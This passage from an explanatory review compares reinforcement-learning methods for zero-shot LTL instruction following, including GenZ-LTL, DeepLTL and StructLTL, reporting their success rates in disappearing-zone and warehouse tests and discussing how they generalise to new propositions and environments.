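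GenZ-LTL had a clearer advantage in safety. In one task, the robot had to visit blue and green repeatedly and never touch yellow or magenta. When runs were ten times as long as in training, GenZ-LTL broke the safety rule in 7% of them and DeepLTL in 39%. But if GenZ-LTL's risk stayed constant over time, its probability of satisfying the task over an infinite run would still be 0.

The agent also gives up on a subgoal that takes too long and tries another. This helps with a formula such as ¬yellow U ((blue ∧ green) ∨ magenta) when blue and green never overlap. Agents trained with the other methods tended to get stuck looking for a place that is both blue and green.

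### When the next subgoal becomes impossible

Switching subgoals doesn't help if the agent has already made the rest of the task impossible. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method's greedy choices can miss a solution that exists. In *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) built a version of ZoneEnv to test this. When the robot first enters a purple zone, all the green zones disappear for the rest of the episode.

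For ◇purple ∧ ◇green, the automaton allows either order, but only green first works. GenZ-LTL succeeded in 51% of runs, about as often as if it had picked the order by tossing a coin. DeepLTL succeeded in 90%. With a longer formula,

◇purple ∧ ◇(red ∧ ◇(yellow ∧ (¬red U green)))

GenZ-LTL's success rate fell to 13% and DeepLTL's to 47%. The formula contains no information about disappearing zones, so the agent has to learn from experience that some sequences are worth less than others. A value for the current subgoal alone can't capture this, because reaching purple is easy.

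StructLTL, the new method in these tests, succeeded in 95% of runs on the short formula and 81% on the longer one. Like DeepLTL, it reads a sequence, but it replaces each list of label sets with a short Boolean formula. For example, if a, b, c and d can hold in any combination, the four label sets {a}, {a, b}, {a, d} and {a, b, d} become a ∧ ¬c. The network builds its representation of this condition from its representations of a and c. An attention mechanism then adjusts the representation of the current step according to later steps, usually giving nearer ones more weight.

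StructLTL's second test environment is a warehouse where a robot carries crates and vases between regions, so several propositions can hold at once. The table averages the reported success rates on tasks that a finite run can complete.

| Tasks | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disappearing zones: three formulas that require planning ahead | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
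| Disappearing zones: five other formulas | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Warehouse: five simpler formulas | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Warehouse: five formulas with complex combinations | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.92 |

GenZ-LTL is as good as StructLTL on the other five formulas, and its successful runs there are shorter. Its simplified sensor readings don't work in the warehouse, so Jackermeier and colleagues had to use a version without them there.

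Agents trained on conditions with at most two propositions joined by "and" were also tested on conditions with three. When the robot had to hold a crate and a vase in region A, StructLTL succeeded 97% of the time and DeepLTL 78%. When it also had to put both down there, the rates were 96% and 4%. Building a condition from its parts seems to help most when the agent hasn't practised that combination.

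All of these automaton-based methods have to build the automaton first, which is infeasible for some long formulas, though it took about 0.4 seconds for the warehouse tasks that Jackermeier and colleagues timed. Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026), in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, build only the parts they need as the agent acts. Each automaton state carries structured information from the translation, which they turn into the policy's task input. They report that the method handles full LTL and scales to complex formulas on which existing methods fail.

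### New propositions and new surroundings

A new formula for DeepLTL or StructLTL can recombine propositions from training but can't introduce new ones. StructLTL learns a separate representation for each proposition, so a policy trained with red, green and yellow has none for orange. *PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) aims to generalise across propositions by using predicates with parameters. If colour were a parameter instead of a name, for instance, a policy could in principle interpret a shade between two it had trained on.

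Most of these methods also assume a labelling function that correctly identifies which propositions hold. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) removes this assumption. Its agent learns to recognise propositions in raw observations while it learns the policy, using only the formulas and its own runs. It then uses the propositions it recognises to track its progress. A recognition error can make the agent treat an unsatisfied formula as satisfied, so a guarantee that assumes correct labels no longer applies.

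Policies in LetterWorld and ZoneEnv already see new layouts during training, because the letters and zones are placed differently in each episode. Guo and colleagues also changed the size of the zones and the number of each colour. Larger and more numerous zones lowered every method's success rate, since the robot had less room to avoid them, but GenZ-LTL still had the highest success rate and the fewest violations. The robot's dynamics stayed the same, so these tests don't show how well the policies would work with a heavier robot or a slippery floor.
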